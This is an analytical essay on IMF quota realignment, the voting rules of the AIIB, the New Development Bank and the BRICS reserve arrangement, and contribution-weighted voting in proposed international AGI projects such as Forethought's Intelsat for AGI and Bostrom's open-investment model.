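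The principles do not define excess, which members could measure in percentage points or in proportion to existing shares. Bangladesh is only 0.24 percentage points short of its calculated share, but closing that gap would more than double its share. A limit in percentage points would therefore restrain China but let Bangladesh catch up, while a proportional limit would restrain both.

The poorest members as a group hold a larger quota share than the formula gives them. If their share cannot fall, other over-represented members must give up more of theirs.

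Even a country that expects to gain has good reasons to accept gradual change. A realignment needs 85 percent of the votes, and governments are more likely to accept a modest loss than a large one. Calculated shares also change when statisticians revise their estimates, so limiting each step reduces how far members act on figures that may soon change. But gradual change closes the gap between a country's actual and calculated shares only if realignments continue and outpace the gap's growth. China's gap has widened since 2010, and there has been no further realignment.

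### What the main parties want

The United States has not rejected realignment. In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the IMFC that shareholding should reflect members' relative positions in the world economy. But he said the case for future reviews must rest on "resource adequacy needs" and any realignment must follow a new quota formula (*Statement by Mr. Bessent*, 2026).

He kept both conditions in October and added that the Fund has enough resources, according to the news summary *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). Together these positions leave little room for the 17th Review to change anything. If quotas should rise only when the Fund needs money, and it already has enough, there will be no general increase through which to shift shares. Bessent cited the Diriyah principles in support, but under them a review is an opportunity to examine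 how quotas are distributed as well as whether resources are adequate.

The size of an increase does limit how far shares can move. If the whole of a future increase followed the present formula, with calculated shares unchanged, these would be the results:

| Increase in total quotas | Part of each gap closed | China's quota share (%) | Japan's quota share (%) | US quota share (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
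| None | 0 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 17.4 |
| 10 percent | 9% | 7.1 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 25 percent | 20% | 8.0 | 6.0 | 16.9 |
| 50 percent | 33% | 9.1 | 5.8 | 16.5 |
| 100 percent | 50% | 10.5 | 5.4 | 16.1 |

The United States would keep its veto in every row. Members could realign shares with much less new money by raising only a few quotas, as they did in 2006 for China, Korea, Mexico and Turkey. Raising only China's quota, by an amount equal to about 2.9 percent of total quotas, would lift its share to 9 percent and leave the United States with 16.9 percent. The fact that the Fund now has enough money is therefore a weak reason to leave shares alone, though such an increase would still need American votes and other members might well call it excessive.

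The demand for a new formula is easier to defend. Members acknowledged in the preamble to the principles that they disagree about whether the 2008 formula still meets its own standards, and they have agreed to work on a replacement. The United States also has an interest in a new formula, since it looks over-represented under the present one but not by economic size alone. A formula that relied more on GDP would probably support the existing US share and disadvantage countries that gain from the weight on trade.

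China also wants a new formula, and it wants a date. In October 2025, central bank governor Pan Gongsheng called for a meaningful realignment "as early as possible", according to the People's Bank of China's *Governor Pan Gongsheng Attended the 52nd Meeting*. He pressed the Fund on quotas again in April 2026, according to Jennings's *China presses IMF for quota reform, better surveillance of advanced economies*.

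By October 2026, the requests of Pan Gongsheng, governor of the People's Bank of China, had become more specific. He urged the countries that had not completed the 16th Review to finish their domestic procedures, and asked members to agree on a formula soon and set a clear timetable and roadmap for the 17th. TMTPost carried the statement in *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议*, a Chinese news item credited to the central bank.

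Developing countries coordinate their positions on monetary affairs through the Group of Twenty-Four (G-24), whose members include India, Brazil, Nigeria and Argentina. China attends as an observer. The G-24's *Communiqué* (2026), issued in April, called for timely completion of the 16th Review and "meaningful progress" on the 17th. The ministers said the fundamental goal of quota reform is to give all emerging and developing economies more voice, with shares that reflect changes in economic weight and protection for the poorest.

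That wording keeps the group united by avoiding the conflict between members that would gain under the present formula, mostly in Asia, and those that would lose. Developing countries cannot all gain share unless rich countries give up more than the formula requires. The G-24 also did not ask for a date or figure, so its position puts less pressure on the United States than China's does.

### Are agreed principles progress?

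None of the promises since 2010 has produced a realignment. Each committed members to review, develop or discuss something by a set date, but none specified what would happen if they failed to agree. When talks fail, the existing shares stay in place, so members that hold more than their calculated shares can support realignment in general, object to each particular version, and keep their shares when the deadline passes.

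The record since 2016 gives a country with too few votes good reason to discount a promise to correct its share later, particularly when the promise comes in exchange for money now. It does not prove that members will never realign quotas again, because it covers only two completed reviews and the same government could block a change in both.

Defenders of the Diriyah principles can reply that they are a first step toward agreement. All the committee's members, including the United States, have endorsed a text under which changes in quota shares should reduce representation gaps, and they did so at a bad time for cooperation. The Bretton Woods Project (2026) saw growing disunity among the major shareholders that April and noted that the committee's statement had dropped its usual calls to defend multilateralism. The committee's chairman, Mohammed Aljadaan, called the principles a "significant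 collective achievement" in *Chair's Statement*, and the G-24 also welcomed them.

This reply is partly convincing. A government that wants to keep its present share indefinitely now has to explain how that fits a text it endorsed, and a shared list of aims may save time when members discuss the formula. But the agreed text has not yet led to action. In October 2025 the IMFC looked forward to finishing national approvals for the 16th Review "with no further delay", and it repeated the phrase in April 2026.

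In the principles, members also promise less than they once did. In 2009 the G20 leaders named a figure for the quota shift they wanted, and a realignment followed the next year. The principles contain no figure, and each side can cite the part that supports its position. A new formula agreed before December 2028, with a date for applying it, would be much stronger evidence of progress.

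## How China and other rising powers responded

China, India and Brazil all have junior weight in the IMF. Their voting shares are far below that of the United States, and China's is also far below what its economy would suggest. All three have remained members, which could count as accepting junior weight, but "accepting" can mean different things:

- A government endorses the terms if it treats its share as fair, or at least stops asking for a larger one.
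- It stays while contesting the terms if it pays in and follows the rules but keeps demanding a larger share.
- It stays while building alternatives if it also puts money into other institutions that give it more weight.

China, India and Brazil have each contested the distribution of votes at the Fund while also building new institutions. China has built the most. India has taken a junior position in both a Chinese-led bank and the Fund. Brazil helped found two of the new institutions, and one of its directors at the Fund proposed a way around the American veto.

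China, India and Brazil have not endorsed their present shares, but they do endorse the rule that ties votes to contributions. In July 2025 they set out a common position through BRICS, a group named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa that now includes other countries. The group's finance ministers and central bank governors wanted quotas to keep determining both what members contribute and how many votes they hold, and asked for more basic votes for small countries (BRICS, 2025). The three countries' support for contribution-weighted voting is not surprising, because it gives them more votes than equal voting would. China now has about 6.1 percent of the votes, India 2.6 and Brazil 2.2, whereas each would have 0.52 percent if the Fund's 191 members had equal votes.

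### Why they stayed

Governments have left other institutions over their standing in them. Lipscy, in *Renegotiating the World Order*, writes that Brazil withdrew from the League of Nations in 1926 because the League planned to give Germany, but not Brazil, a permanent seat on its Council. Brazil refused a "semi-permanent" seat and never returned. In 1984 the United States threatened to leave UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, where it paid the largest share of the budget but was often outvoted. It then left and stayed out for nearly twenty years.

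No large member has left the IMF over its votes, and the countries that want more votes have kept putting in money. The five original BRICS members consented to the quota increase agreed in 2023, although it would not raise their shares. China has also lent to the Fund outside its quota, though these loans earn it no votes. It was one of the countries that offered the Fund temporary credit lines in 2012. *Advance IMF Reform Plan* (Wu, 2015) puts the total at nearly $500 billion from 38 lenders.

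Membership has also brought China a senior post at the Fund and a place for the renminbi in the basket of currencies behind the SDR, neither of which depended on Congress. Li Bo, a Chinese official, was one of the Fund's deputy managing directors until the end of November 2026. The managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, proposed China's vice-minister of finance to succeed him, according to China Daily's *Liao Min proposed to succeed Li Bo as IMF deputy managing director* (2026). The choice of another Chinese official suggests that China can now count on the post. The post brings status and access to the informal networks through which, as Lipscy notes, governments learn about an organisation's policies and influence them. The renminbi's inclusion in the basket, which dates from 2016, also brings status.

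Staying in the IMF is weak evidence that a member is satisfied. A country that left would lose access to emergency loans, its share of any new SDRs and its chance of a larger quota. Even a dissatisfied country might well stay for those reasons alone.

### Contesting the shares

Chinese officials criticised the delay to the 2010 reform without threatening action. After Congress left the reform out of its spending law in December 2014, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was "deeply disappointed" and would keep urging Washington to approve it, according to the Nation's *China ‘deeply disappointed’ by America’s snub of IMF reform*. When Congress approved the reform a year later, the People's Bank of China promised in *The PBC Welcomes the Ratification by the U.S. Congress* (2015) to work further with other members to improve the Fund's quotas and governance.

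Wu, a researcher at the China Foundation for International Studies, was blunter and accused the United States of procrastinating to protect its dominance. Wu also described a proposal by the American economists Fred Bergsten and Edwin Truman to go ahead without the United States. One version would have made the 2012 credit lines permanent and let the lenders decide how to use them. This plan would still have strengthened the Fund, because the money would have financed its lending.

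India's and Brazil's directors at the Fund looked for partial solutions in 2015, as Bretton Woods Project's *Developing countries seek to bypass stalled IMF and World Bank reform* reported. Indian director Rakesh Mohan saw growing openness to special increases for the most under-represented countries, including China and India. Brazilian director Otaviano Canuto preferred a comprehensive solution but thought an interim one more likely. His predecessor, Paulo Nogueira Batista Jr., had proposed separating the quota increase from the amendment on the Executive Board, which would have temporarily ended the American veto.

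The complaints continued after the reform took effect. According to a commentary from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, emerging economies had gained 2.6 percentage points of votes, while their economic weight had risen by about 20 points over a decade. In July 2025, Brazil's President Lula compared the Fund and the World Bank to a "reversed Marshall Plan" in which poorer countries finance richer ones, BRICS Brasil reported. In the *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)*, published by El Ciudadano, the group's leaders again sought more representation for developing countries in global decision-making.

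These governments want a larger role in the IMF and have not proposed to replace it. In 2025, BRICS ministers wanted it to remain at the centre of the global system of emergency lending, with their own arrangement as a complement. In China Daily's *Quota reform will help bolster IMF's credibility* (2026), Lin Jianhai, a former secretary of the IMF, similarly called for more influence for emerging economies and a continued core role for the IMF, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization.

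### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

Chinese President Xi Jinping proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in 2013. It lends for projects such as transport links and renewable energy, so it is more like the World Bank than the IMF in its work. According to China Daily's *Top 10 shareholders of the Asia Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2015), the AIIB was the first major multilateral lender in which developing countries held most of the shares and votes.

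The founders of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) agreed on authorised capital of $100 billion, of which China would provide $29.78 billion. This gave China 30.34 percent of the capital that members took up, compared with 8.52 percent for India, 6.66 percent for Russia and 4.57 percent for Germany, according to Global Trade Review's *AIIB launches with China behind the wheel*.

China's voting share in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) was lower than its shareholding, at 26.06 percent, because the bank gives basic votes to every member and extra votes to its founders. According to the AIIB, these votes reduce the share of total voting power based on shareholding to less than 90 percent, whereas quotas account for about 94.5 percent of voting power at the IMF. The Chinese-led bank therefore ties votes to money somewhat less closely than the IMF does.

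China still has a veto over AIIB decisions that require a "super majority", which is three-quarters of the votes and two-thirds of the members. The Center for Global Development pointed out that China holds slightly more than the 25 percent of votes it needs to block such decisions. China's margin is just over one percentage point, compared with about one and a half points for the United States at the IMF. Because two-thirds of the members must agree, any 20 of the 57 founding members could also block them, however small their shares.

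Members of the AIIB need a super majority to suspend another member, according to an AIIB filing, and to choose the bank's president. Scott Morris of the Center for Global Development told Russell that China's veto over the choice of president formalised its power in a way that other multilateral development banks do not. Ordinary projects need only a majority of votes cast, according to the South China Morning Post's *Voting rights reflect Beijing's leading role in AIIB*, so China cannot approve or reject a loan alone if every member votes.

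tralac's *AIIB nears completion but China's global leader status remains in question* reported that China had tried to reassure traditional donor countries by saying it would forgo a veto. Its voting share gave it one anyway. China could have avoided this by subscribing a little less or accepting a lower threshold. It did neither, which suggests that it objects more to having too little weight at the IMF than to vetoes in general.

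India contests its voting share in the IMF but has accepted a junior position in the AIIB, where China, a strategic rival, holds a veto. India is the AIIB's second-largest shareholder, but it has less than a third of China's capital share and no veto of its own.

### The New Development Bank

The five original BRICS countries signed the agreement for the New Development Bank (NDB) in Fortaleza, Brazil, on 15 July 2014. Like the AIIB, the NDB finances infrastructure. The *Agreement on the New Development Bank* required each founder to subscribe $10 billion and pay in $2 billion of it in seven instalments. The bank can call for the rest if it needs the money to meet its debts.

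At the New Development Bank, each member's votes equal its shares, with no basic votes, so voting is still weighted by contribution. The five founders each began with 20 percent of the votes because they agreed to contribute equal sums, although China had by far the largest economy and could easily have paid more. The presidency rotates among the founders, and the headquarters are in Shanghai.

No founder has a veto. Changes to the bank's capital and the admission of new members need the support of four of the five founders and two-thirds of all votes, so two founders together can block them.

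The BRICS countries, which founded the New Development Bank, gave other members less favorable terms than they gave one another. The bank's agreement rules out any capital subscription that would reduce the founders' combined share below 55 percent or raise any other member's above 7 percent. A later member's economy could grow to many times the size of South Africa's or Brazil's, and its share would still be capped at 7 percent. The BRICS countries complain that the IMF's shares reflect an earlier world economy, but their own bank protects its founders more strongly than the IMF does. No IMF rule guarantees the founding members a minimum share of the votes.

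### The Contingent Reserve Arrangement

On the same day, the five countries signed a treaty for the Contingent Reserve Arrangement (CRA), which most closely resembles the IMF in what it does. Each member promises to provide dollars to any other that has balance of payments problems. Members keep their money until one asks for help. The borrower's central bank then exchanges its own currency for dollars from the others, and later reverses the exchange with interest.

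The treaty text from BRICS (2016) sets the commitments and the most that each member can draw. It divides 5 percent of the votes equally and the rest in proportion to commitments. The results are as follows:

| Member | Commitment ($ billion) | Share of votes (%) | Maximum drawing ($ billion) | Part available without an IMF programme ($ billion) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| China | 41 | 39.95 | 20.5 | 6.15 |
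| Brazil, India and Russia (each) | 18 | 18.10 | 18.0 | 5.40 |
| South Africa | 5 | 5.75 | 10.0 | 3.00 |

The voting rule is almost a copy of the Fund's. The countries that would provide the money decide on a request by simple majority, and the borrower has no vote. The negotiators kept China just short of a veto over these requests. If Brazil asked for help, China would have 48.8 percent of the remaining votes, so Russia, India and South Africa could together approve the request without it. Changes to the commitments or the borrowing limits need consensus, so any member can veto them.

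A member can draw only 30 percent of its maximum without an IMF programme. To draw the other 70 percent, it must have a conditional loan arrangement with the Fund and be meeting the conditions. Even to draw the smaller part, it must comply with its obligations to the Fund on economic surveillance and data. It must also repay a drawing outside an IMF programme sooner, after six months with up to three renewals, compared with a year and up to two renewals for a drawing linked to one.

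Without an IMF program, Brazil could therefore borrow at most $5.4 billion from its partners. By comparison, Argentina owed the IMF about $57 billion in January 2026. The CRA's members can raise the 30 percent limit by consensus, but creditors have good reason to keep it low because, for loans above it, the Fund checks the borrower's finances and takes the blame for unpopular conditions. China, as the largest provider, has the most to lose if a borrower does not repay.

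### Size compared with the IMF

The new institutions are substantial, but only the BRICS Contingent Reserve Arrangement (CRA) does the IMF's job, and it has hardly operated. IMPRI, an Indian policy institute, calls it "mostly dormant". In May 2026, BRICS ministers called for strengthening it and welcomed interest from new members, according to News On AIR (2026).

| Institution | Capital or commitments | Lending |
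|---|---|---|
| IMF | About $657 billion in quotas, plus borrowed resources | $124.6 billion outstanding in January 2026 |
| AIIB | $100 billion authorised at its foundation | More than $79 billion approved by September 2026 |
| NDB | $50 billion initially subscribed | $44 billion approved by the end of June 2026 |
| CRA | $100 billion committed | Mostly dormant |

The AIIB figure comes from Xinhua's *AIIB annual meeting eyes greater development impact, innovation* (2026) and the NDB figure from *Die Neue Entwicklungsbank erweitert ihre Zusammenarbeit* (2026), a news item from the Chinese broadcaster CRI. The lending figures are not strictly comparable. The two banks' totals are approvals since they opened, including money they may not yet have paid out, while the IMF's is what borrowers still owed on one date.

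Both banks have attracted members beyond their founders. The AIIB has 111 approved members and aims to double its annual financing to about $20 billion by 2030. The NDB reached ten members when Uzbekistan joined in June 2026. The banks give China and its partners more say over development finance, but a government that runs out of dollars still has to get most of its help from the IMF.

### The delay in Congress as a cause

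The Bretton Woods Project argued in 2015 that the deadlock over the 2010 reform had contributed to the emergence of alternatives such as the NDB. It added that the BRICS countries had explicitly named their weak representation in the IMF and the World Bank as a motive. The dates support this only in part:

| Institution | First decision or proposal | Founding text signed | Progress of the 2010 reform |
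|---|---|---|---|
| NDB | 2012 | July 2014 | The US administration made its first formal budget request only in 2013 |
| AIIB | 2013 | June 2015 | Congress turned down the budget request in January 2014 |
| CRA | By July 2014 | July 2014 | Congress had turned down the request six months before the signing |

The BRICS leaders decided on the New Development Bank in 2012 and Xi proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2013, before Congress turned down the budget request. The refusals of 2014 therefore cannot explain those decisions, though they may have encouraged governments to carry them out. An explanation based on the refusals fits the Contingent Reserve Arrangement better, given its date and function. But governments that had lost patience with the IMF are unlikely to have made 70 percent of each member's drawing limit depend on it.

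What the two banks do also makes it harder to argue that the delay at the IMF was the main cause. If it had been, the Fund's critics would probably have built a rival lender for financial crises, but they put most of their effort into infrastructure, which is the World Bank's field. Frustration with the Fund may still have led them to create new lenders in the field where that was easiest.

The founding documents give other motives. The NDB agreement cites developing countries' difficulty in financing infrastructure, and the CRA treaty cites pressure on members' balance of payments. Neither preamble mentions IMF votes. AIIB's *Report on the Articles of Agreement of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2022) stresses Asia's need for long-term finance. Diplomatic texts tend to leave out grievances, so this omission does not refute the Bretton Woods Project's account. But the banks' later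 lending confirms that the demand for infrastructure was real.

China also had its own reasons to start a new bank. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB)*, the bank began as a way to finance Xi's plan for trade routes across Asia and to Europe, now known as the Belt and Road Initiative. China's large official reserves gave it surplus capital to invest abroad, and it could gain far more influence for its money in a new bank than in the IMF. Its subscription of about $30 billion gave it 26 percent of the AIIB's votes, while its IMF quota, worth about $42 billion, gives it 6 percent, and the other IMF members would not let it subscribe more.

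Prompt approval of the reform would still have left China under-represented, with 6.1 percent of the IMF's votes in 2012, well below its economic weight. The AIIB opened on 16 January 2016, ten days before the reform took effect, and its backers kept expanding it afterwards. The delay probably strengthened the case for alternatives and made it easier to win support for them. Even without the delay, under-representation, demand for infrastructure and Chinese foreign policy would probably have produced at least the two banks.

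### When members redistribute shares

The political scientist Phillip Lipscy argues more generally that whether an institution gives rising powers more weight depends on its members' outside options, meaning the other ways a dissatisfied member could pursue the same goals.

Many kinds of donors can provide development aid, including single governments and private organisations, so a member that feels under-represented in a development bank can credibly threaten to take its money elsewhere. This gives the other members reason to offer it a larger share. Crisis lending, by contrast, requires worldwide monitoring, large sums at short notice and political cover for harsh conditions, all of which favour a single global institution. A threat to leave the IMF is therefore less credible, and the members with the largest shares can more easily ignore it.

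Lipscy (2015), in *Explaining Institutional Change*, tested this by comparing the IMF with the World Bank. The two have the same members and similar rules, so he argues that their different fields of work explain differences in how they redistribute shares. He found that bargaining outcomes had diverged sharply, as his theory predicted.

Japan is one of Lipscy's main cases. In the early 1980s it had the world's second-largest economy and wanted more votes, more Japanese staff and more respect for its approach to development. Its officials threatened to withhold contributions from both the IMF and the World Bank, and achieved their goals much faster at the World Bank. Lipscy also compared the G7 countries' shares of IMF votes with their shares of world GDP, and found that Germany, Italy and Japan were still under-represented more than half a century after losing the Second World War.

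The slow adjustment of IMF voting shares once hurt Japan but now benefits it. Japan still has slightly more votes than China, although its economy is now much smaller. A rising power might tolerate a low share for some time if it expected to keep a high one after its own growth slowed.

The theory fits what the BRICS countries built. They created new banks in development finance, where countries have many alternatives, and tied their crisis fund to the IMF. The theory also explains why the new banks have given them so little leverage over quotas. China can finance a railway through the AIIB, but that does not make a threat to leave the IMF more credible, and IMF members have not realigned quotas since the AIIB opened.

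The comparison between the IMF and the World Bank can prove only so much, partly because their voting rules differ. Forethought lists a 75 percent majority for increasing the capital of the World Bank's main lending arm, compared with 85 percent for changing IMF quotas. A member with a fifth of the votes could therefore block a quota change at the Fund but not a capital increase at the Bank. Shares may have moved faster at the Bank partly because no single government could stop an increase.

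Outside options in crisis lending also cannot easily explain why IMF members realigned quotas between 2006 and 2010 and then stopped. Wu suggests that the United States promoted reform when it urgently needed emerging economies' help in the financial crisis, then lost interest as its own economy recovered. American opposition to a quota increase in 2019 fits this explanation. Lipscy could reply that a country with money to withhold has leverage, as Japan did. But this leverage depends on how badly the institution needs funds, which can change quickly even when its field of work stays the same.

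A reviewer of Kaya's book on formal and informal power in the World Bank, the IMF and the G20 drew the lesson that rising states may turn to new forums when established powers yield too slowly. This reverses the causation in Lipscy's account, in which outside options lead to reform. Both effects could occur in sequence, which would make it hard to tell how much each contributed by comparing two institutions.

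Countries could also act together to create an outside option in crisis lending. In 2015, for example, Truman suggested a separate structure that members with most of the Fund's quotas could in theory have set up, but they never tried.

Competition does not help every under-represented group. The World Bank's members agreed in 2008 to work towards giving developing countries half the votes, but set no deadline. By May 2015 the share of low-income countries had fallen by 0.1 percentage points to 2.9 percent, according to the Bretton Woods Project, because some members had not taken up their extra shares. Poor countries contribute little and depend on the Bank's loans, so they can hardly threaten to leave. This is consistent with Lipscy's theory, but it means that outside options help countries with money, not necessarily those with the fewest votes.

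### Britain and the Netherlands in the AIIB

Some established powers, though not the United States, have also taken small shares in the China-led AIIB. Britain holds about 3 percent of the votes and the Netherlands about 1 percent, according to Forethought, which cites this as evidence that Western allies might accept weighted voting elsewhere.

Britain and Germany accepted a Chinese veto at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) and a limited role for members from outside the region. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bank's founding articles give regional members 75 percent of the votes and nine of the 12 board seats. The Center for Global Development calculated that Germany would be the only non-regional member with enough votes for its own seat, so Britain would have to share one, although it has its own director at the IMF.

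Britain and the Netherlands were among the 50 countries that signed the founding *Articles of Agreement of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* in Beijing in June 2015, and the Dutch Treaty Database lists both as parties.

Britain's 3 percent of the votes at the AIIB was a smaller concession than it might seem, since Britain has only about 4 percent at the IMF. It subscribed $3.05 billion and, like any member, can withdraw. The bank lends mainly for projects in other countries, so losing a vote there would rarely affect life in Britain or the Netherlands. Both governments could accept a small share of the votes at little risk, but a country that might need an IMF rescue has more reason to care who sets the terms.

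## Votes by contribution in proposed AI bodies

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. Member governments would jointly finance the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), stop training the most advanced models separately, and vote in proportion to their equity. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands would hold small shares, as they agreed to do in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB).

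Forethought presents the plan as work in progress and does not currently intend to pursue this line of research. The author is sure that many of the specifics are wrong, but they are precise enough to show how much can depend on small details of a voting rule.

### The Intelsat for AGI plan

Nine countries would found the project. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would be included because they are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could join later by buying equity, and companies could buy it too.

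| Holder | Equity (%) | Can the holder vote? |
|---|---:|---|
| United States | 52 | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15 | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10 | Unclear |
| Later investors | 23 | Countries can, companies cannot |

Under the plan, a country is in good standing if it has not attacked a member or trained a model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) without the project's permission. These countries would receive half of the reserved equity in equal shares and the other half in proportion to population. If 190 countries qualified, each would get about 0.026 percent from the equal half, close to Tuvalu's 0.03 percent of IMF votes.

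Most decisions would need a simple majority of the votes. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These major decisions include which company to hire, what limits to set on the values that developers build into a model, when to deploy a model or release it for others to run, and whether to amend the treaty. The budget and the size of training runs are not on the list, so the United States could probably settle those alone.

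Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains the reasoning behind this division. Other countries would have real influence over a small number of decisions, and the United States would run the project day to day. Forethought expects this to make the plan less bureaucratic and easier for Washington to accept. It concedes that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way for other countries to gain any say over AGI.

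### How many votes 52 percent of the equity would carry

If some equity carries no votes, the American share of the votes exceeds 52 percent:

US share of votes (%) = 100 × 52 / (100 − n)

Here n is the percentage of equity that carries no votes. The result depends on who buys the 23 percent on sale and on whether the reserved 10 percent votes:

| Equity that votes | Voting equity (%) | US share of votes (%) | Further votes the US needs for two-thirds (points) |
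|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0 | 14.7 |
| All except the reserved 10 percent | 90 | 57.8 | 8.9 |
| All except the 23 percent on sale | 77 | 67.5 | None |
| The founders' equity only | 67 | 77.6 | None |

If all equity holders vote, the United States can decide ordinary matters alone and block major ones, but it needs 14.7 more points to pass a major decision. The other founders' 15 points would be just enough.

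If companies bought the whole 23 percent, the United States alone would hold more than two-thirds of the votes. It would pass that share once 22 points of equity carried no votes. Only the founders' test would then stop it from making major decisions by itself.

Forethought states in its summary that the United States gets 52 percent of the votes, which fits only the first row. Other details point to the later rows. The draft treaty in the plan's appendix lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members but not for countries merely in good standing. Only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on the board of governors. No country could reach 1 percent from the reserved equity alone, since that would take almost a fifth of the world's population. The project would also sell the 23 percent in stages, so the founders might be the only voters at first, when they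 would choose the company to build AGI.

The summary could also be right if members measured majorities against all equity, much as the IMF measures its 85 percent against total voting power. The United States would then hold 52 percent however much equity companies bought, and nonvoting equity would count like votes against a proposal. If only the founders could vote, they would hold 67 percent of the equity and need 66.7 percent to pass a major decision, so any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could block one. The plan does not settle whether the same equity shares would give the United States two-thirds of the votes or give most of its partners a veto.

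The founders' test is therefore important, but it appears only in the plan's summary and main table. The draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the vote share. If governments signed that text and companies bought most of the equity on sale, the United States might be able to amend the treaty alone. Forethought wants "meaningful constraints on US power" over the most important decisions, so it probably left the test out of the treaty by mistake.

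Under the test, the United States would need five of its eight partners to pass a major decision. Any four founders could block one, even though four with average shares would hold only 7.5 percent of the equity. China could buy all 23 percent and still not be able to block anything alone, because it would have less than a third of the votes and would not count as a founder. The test favors members who join at the start, as the founders' guaranteed majority does in the New Development Bank.

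Scientific projects have similarly combined voting by share with counting partners. *TESLA Technical Design Report Part I*, a plan for a particle accelerator, describes the rule at the ESRF, a European X-ray research facility, where a simple majority requires at least half of the shares, with no more than half of the partners opposed. The TESLA planners thought that influence should reflect contributions, but that smaller partners would not identify with a project unless it protected minorities.

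### Command as well as a veto

At the IMF, the United States can block the largest decisions but cannot pass any decision alone. Under the Forethought plan, it could block major decisions and decide ordinary ones alone. The other members' votes could never change the result of an ordinary decision, so their Banzhaf index for those decisions would be zero however much equity they held.

The eight other founders would therefore pay for influence over a short list of questions. Even that influence depends on the United States obeying a vote it has lost, which is harder to ensure when the product is a powerful AI system in American data centres. The plan tries to back the votes with hardware:

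- Half of the project's computing power would be in other founders' territory.
- The leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that shut down the data centres.
- The founders would each hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it.

According to a footnote in the plan, the United States might not accept the switches. The footnote's alternative is for each founder to own a fraction of the chips and be able to destroy that fraction.

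ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, weights votes by contribution, but no member has a majority. According to Forethought, the European Union has 45.6 percent of the votes, while China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States have 9.1 percent each, so the EU needs the support of one other member for a majority. The members must also agree unanimously on the budget, changes to cost sharing, new members, amendments and the choice of director-general. The weights can affect only other decisions, so a member with 9.1 percent has as much say over the largest questions as the EU.

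### Bostrom's model of open investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a model in which governments and private investors around the world could gain influence by buying publicly traded shares in one or more companies that develop AGI under government regulation. His most detailed version has one company, based in the United States. Rival powers could buy shares in it, perhaps up to a limit such as 20 percent for any one country.

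A government that wanted more votes would not need the other shareholders to approve a larger quota, and no legislature could hold up everyone else's purchase. That would remove the obstacle that has kept China's IMF share at 6.4 percent of quotas. But Bostrom also allows for classes of shares with different voting rights, and offers 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share as an illustration. In an imaginary company with 1,000 shares, those numbers could work out like this:

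| Class | Shares | Share of profits (%) | Votes | Share of votes (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 900 | 90.0 | 900 | 31.1 |
| B | 99 | 9.9 | 990 | 34.3 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 34.6 |

The owner of the single class C share would have more votes than all the class A shareholders together. A country that bought a fifth of the company in class A shares would have 6.9 percent of the votes. Bostrom would prefer profits and votes to be widely spread, but he suggests that only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI might be able to buy the stronger classes. The United States could use access to class C as a bargaining chip. Governments might then negotiate over who could buy which class, much as they do over IMF quotas.

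The host government would also have powers that no shareholder could outvote. It could block the company from deploying a model, or halt development until the company met safety standards. American law already lets officials block foreign investments, cap foreign ownership or restrict foreign investors' voting rights in sensitive companies. Bostrom wants the United States to promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell their shares. As a further safeguard, he suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys, so that a group of them, say two-thirds, could halt the data centres.

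Bostrom argues that open investment would be fairer than a project owned by one state. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the global coefficient would be 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for worldwide share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92.

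The gap in ownership is small, but votes could be more concentrated if the company issued several classes of shares. Many investors also leave voting to fund managers, and Bostrom notes that three such managers control about a quarter of the votes in large American companies. He accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but thinks they would have even less under the realistic alternatives.

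### Few proposals take the IMF as their model

Designers of AI institutions more often look to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, or to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Both give each member one vote. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Maas and Villalobos, lists the IMF, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization among bodies that coordinate policy. *Toward a New Multilateralism for AI*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, raises the idea of a "Bretton Woods for algorithms". It uses Bretton Woods as a model for shared rules, which it would base on transparency, accountability and evidence.

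Some proposals reject or limit the link between money and votes. Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, suggests charging members according to how much they benefit but keeping votes separate from contributions, so that developing countries have a larger voice. He cites CERN, where each member has one vote regardless of its contribution. Curl estimates that joint research would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year, far less than the $1 trillion that Forethought warns a single training run could cost by the end of the decade on current trends. Governments may pay a modest fee without asking for extra votes, but they are less likely to do so when paying a large share of $1 trillion.

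Separating votes from money does not stop donors from gaining influence. Curl cites the World Health Organization, which gets more than three-quarters of its budget from voluntary contributions. Some observers thought it was slow to declare the coronavirus pandemic an emergency because it feared losing China's money. A formal voting share at least makes a contributor's influence visible and limits it.

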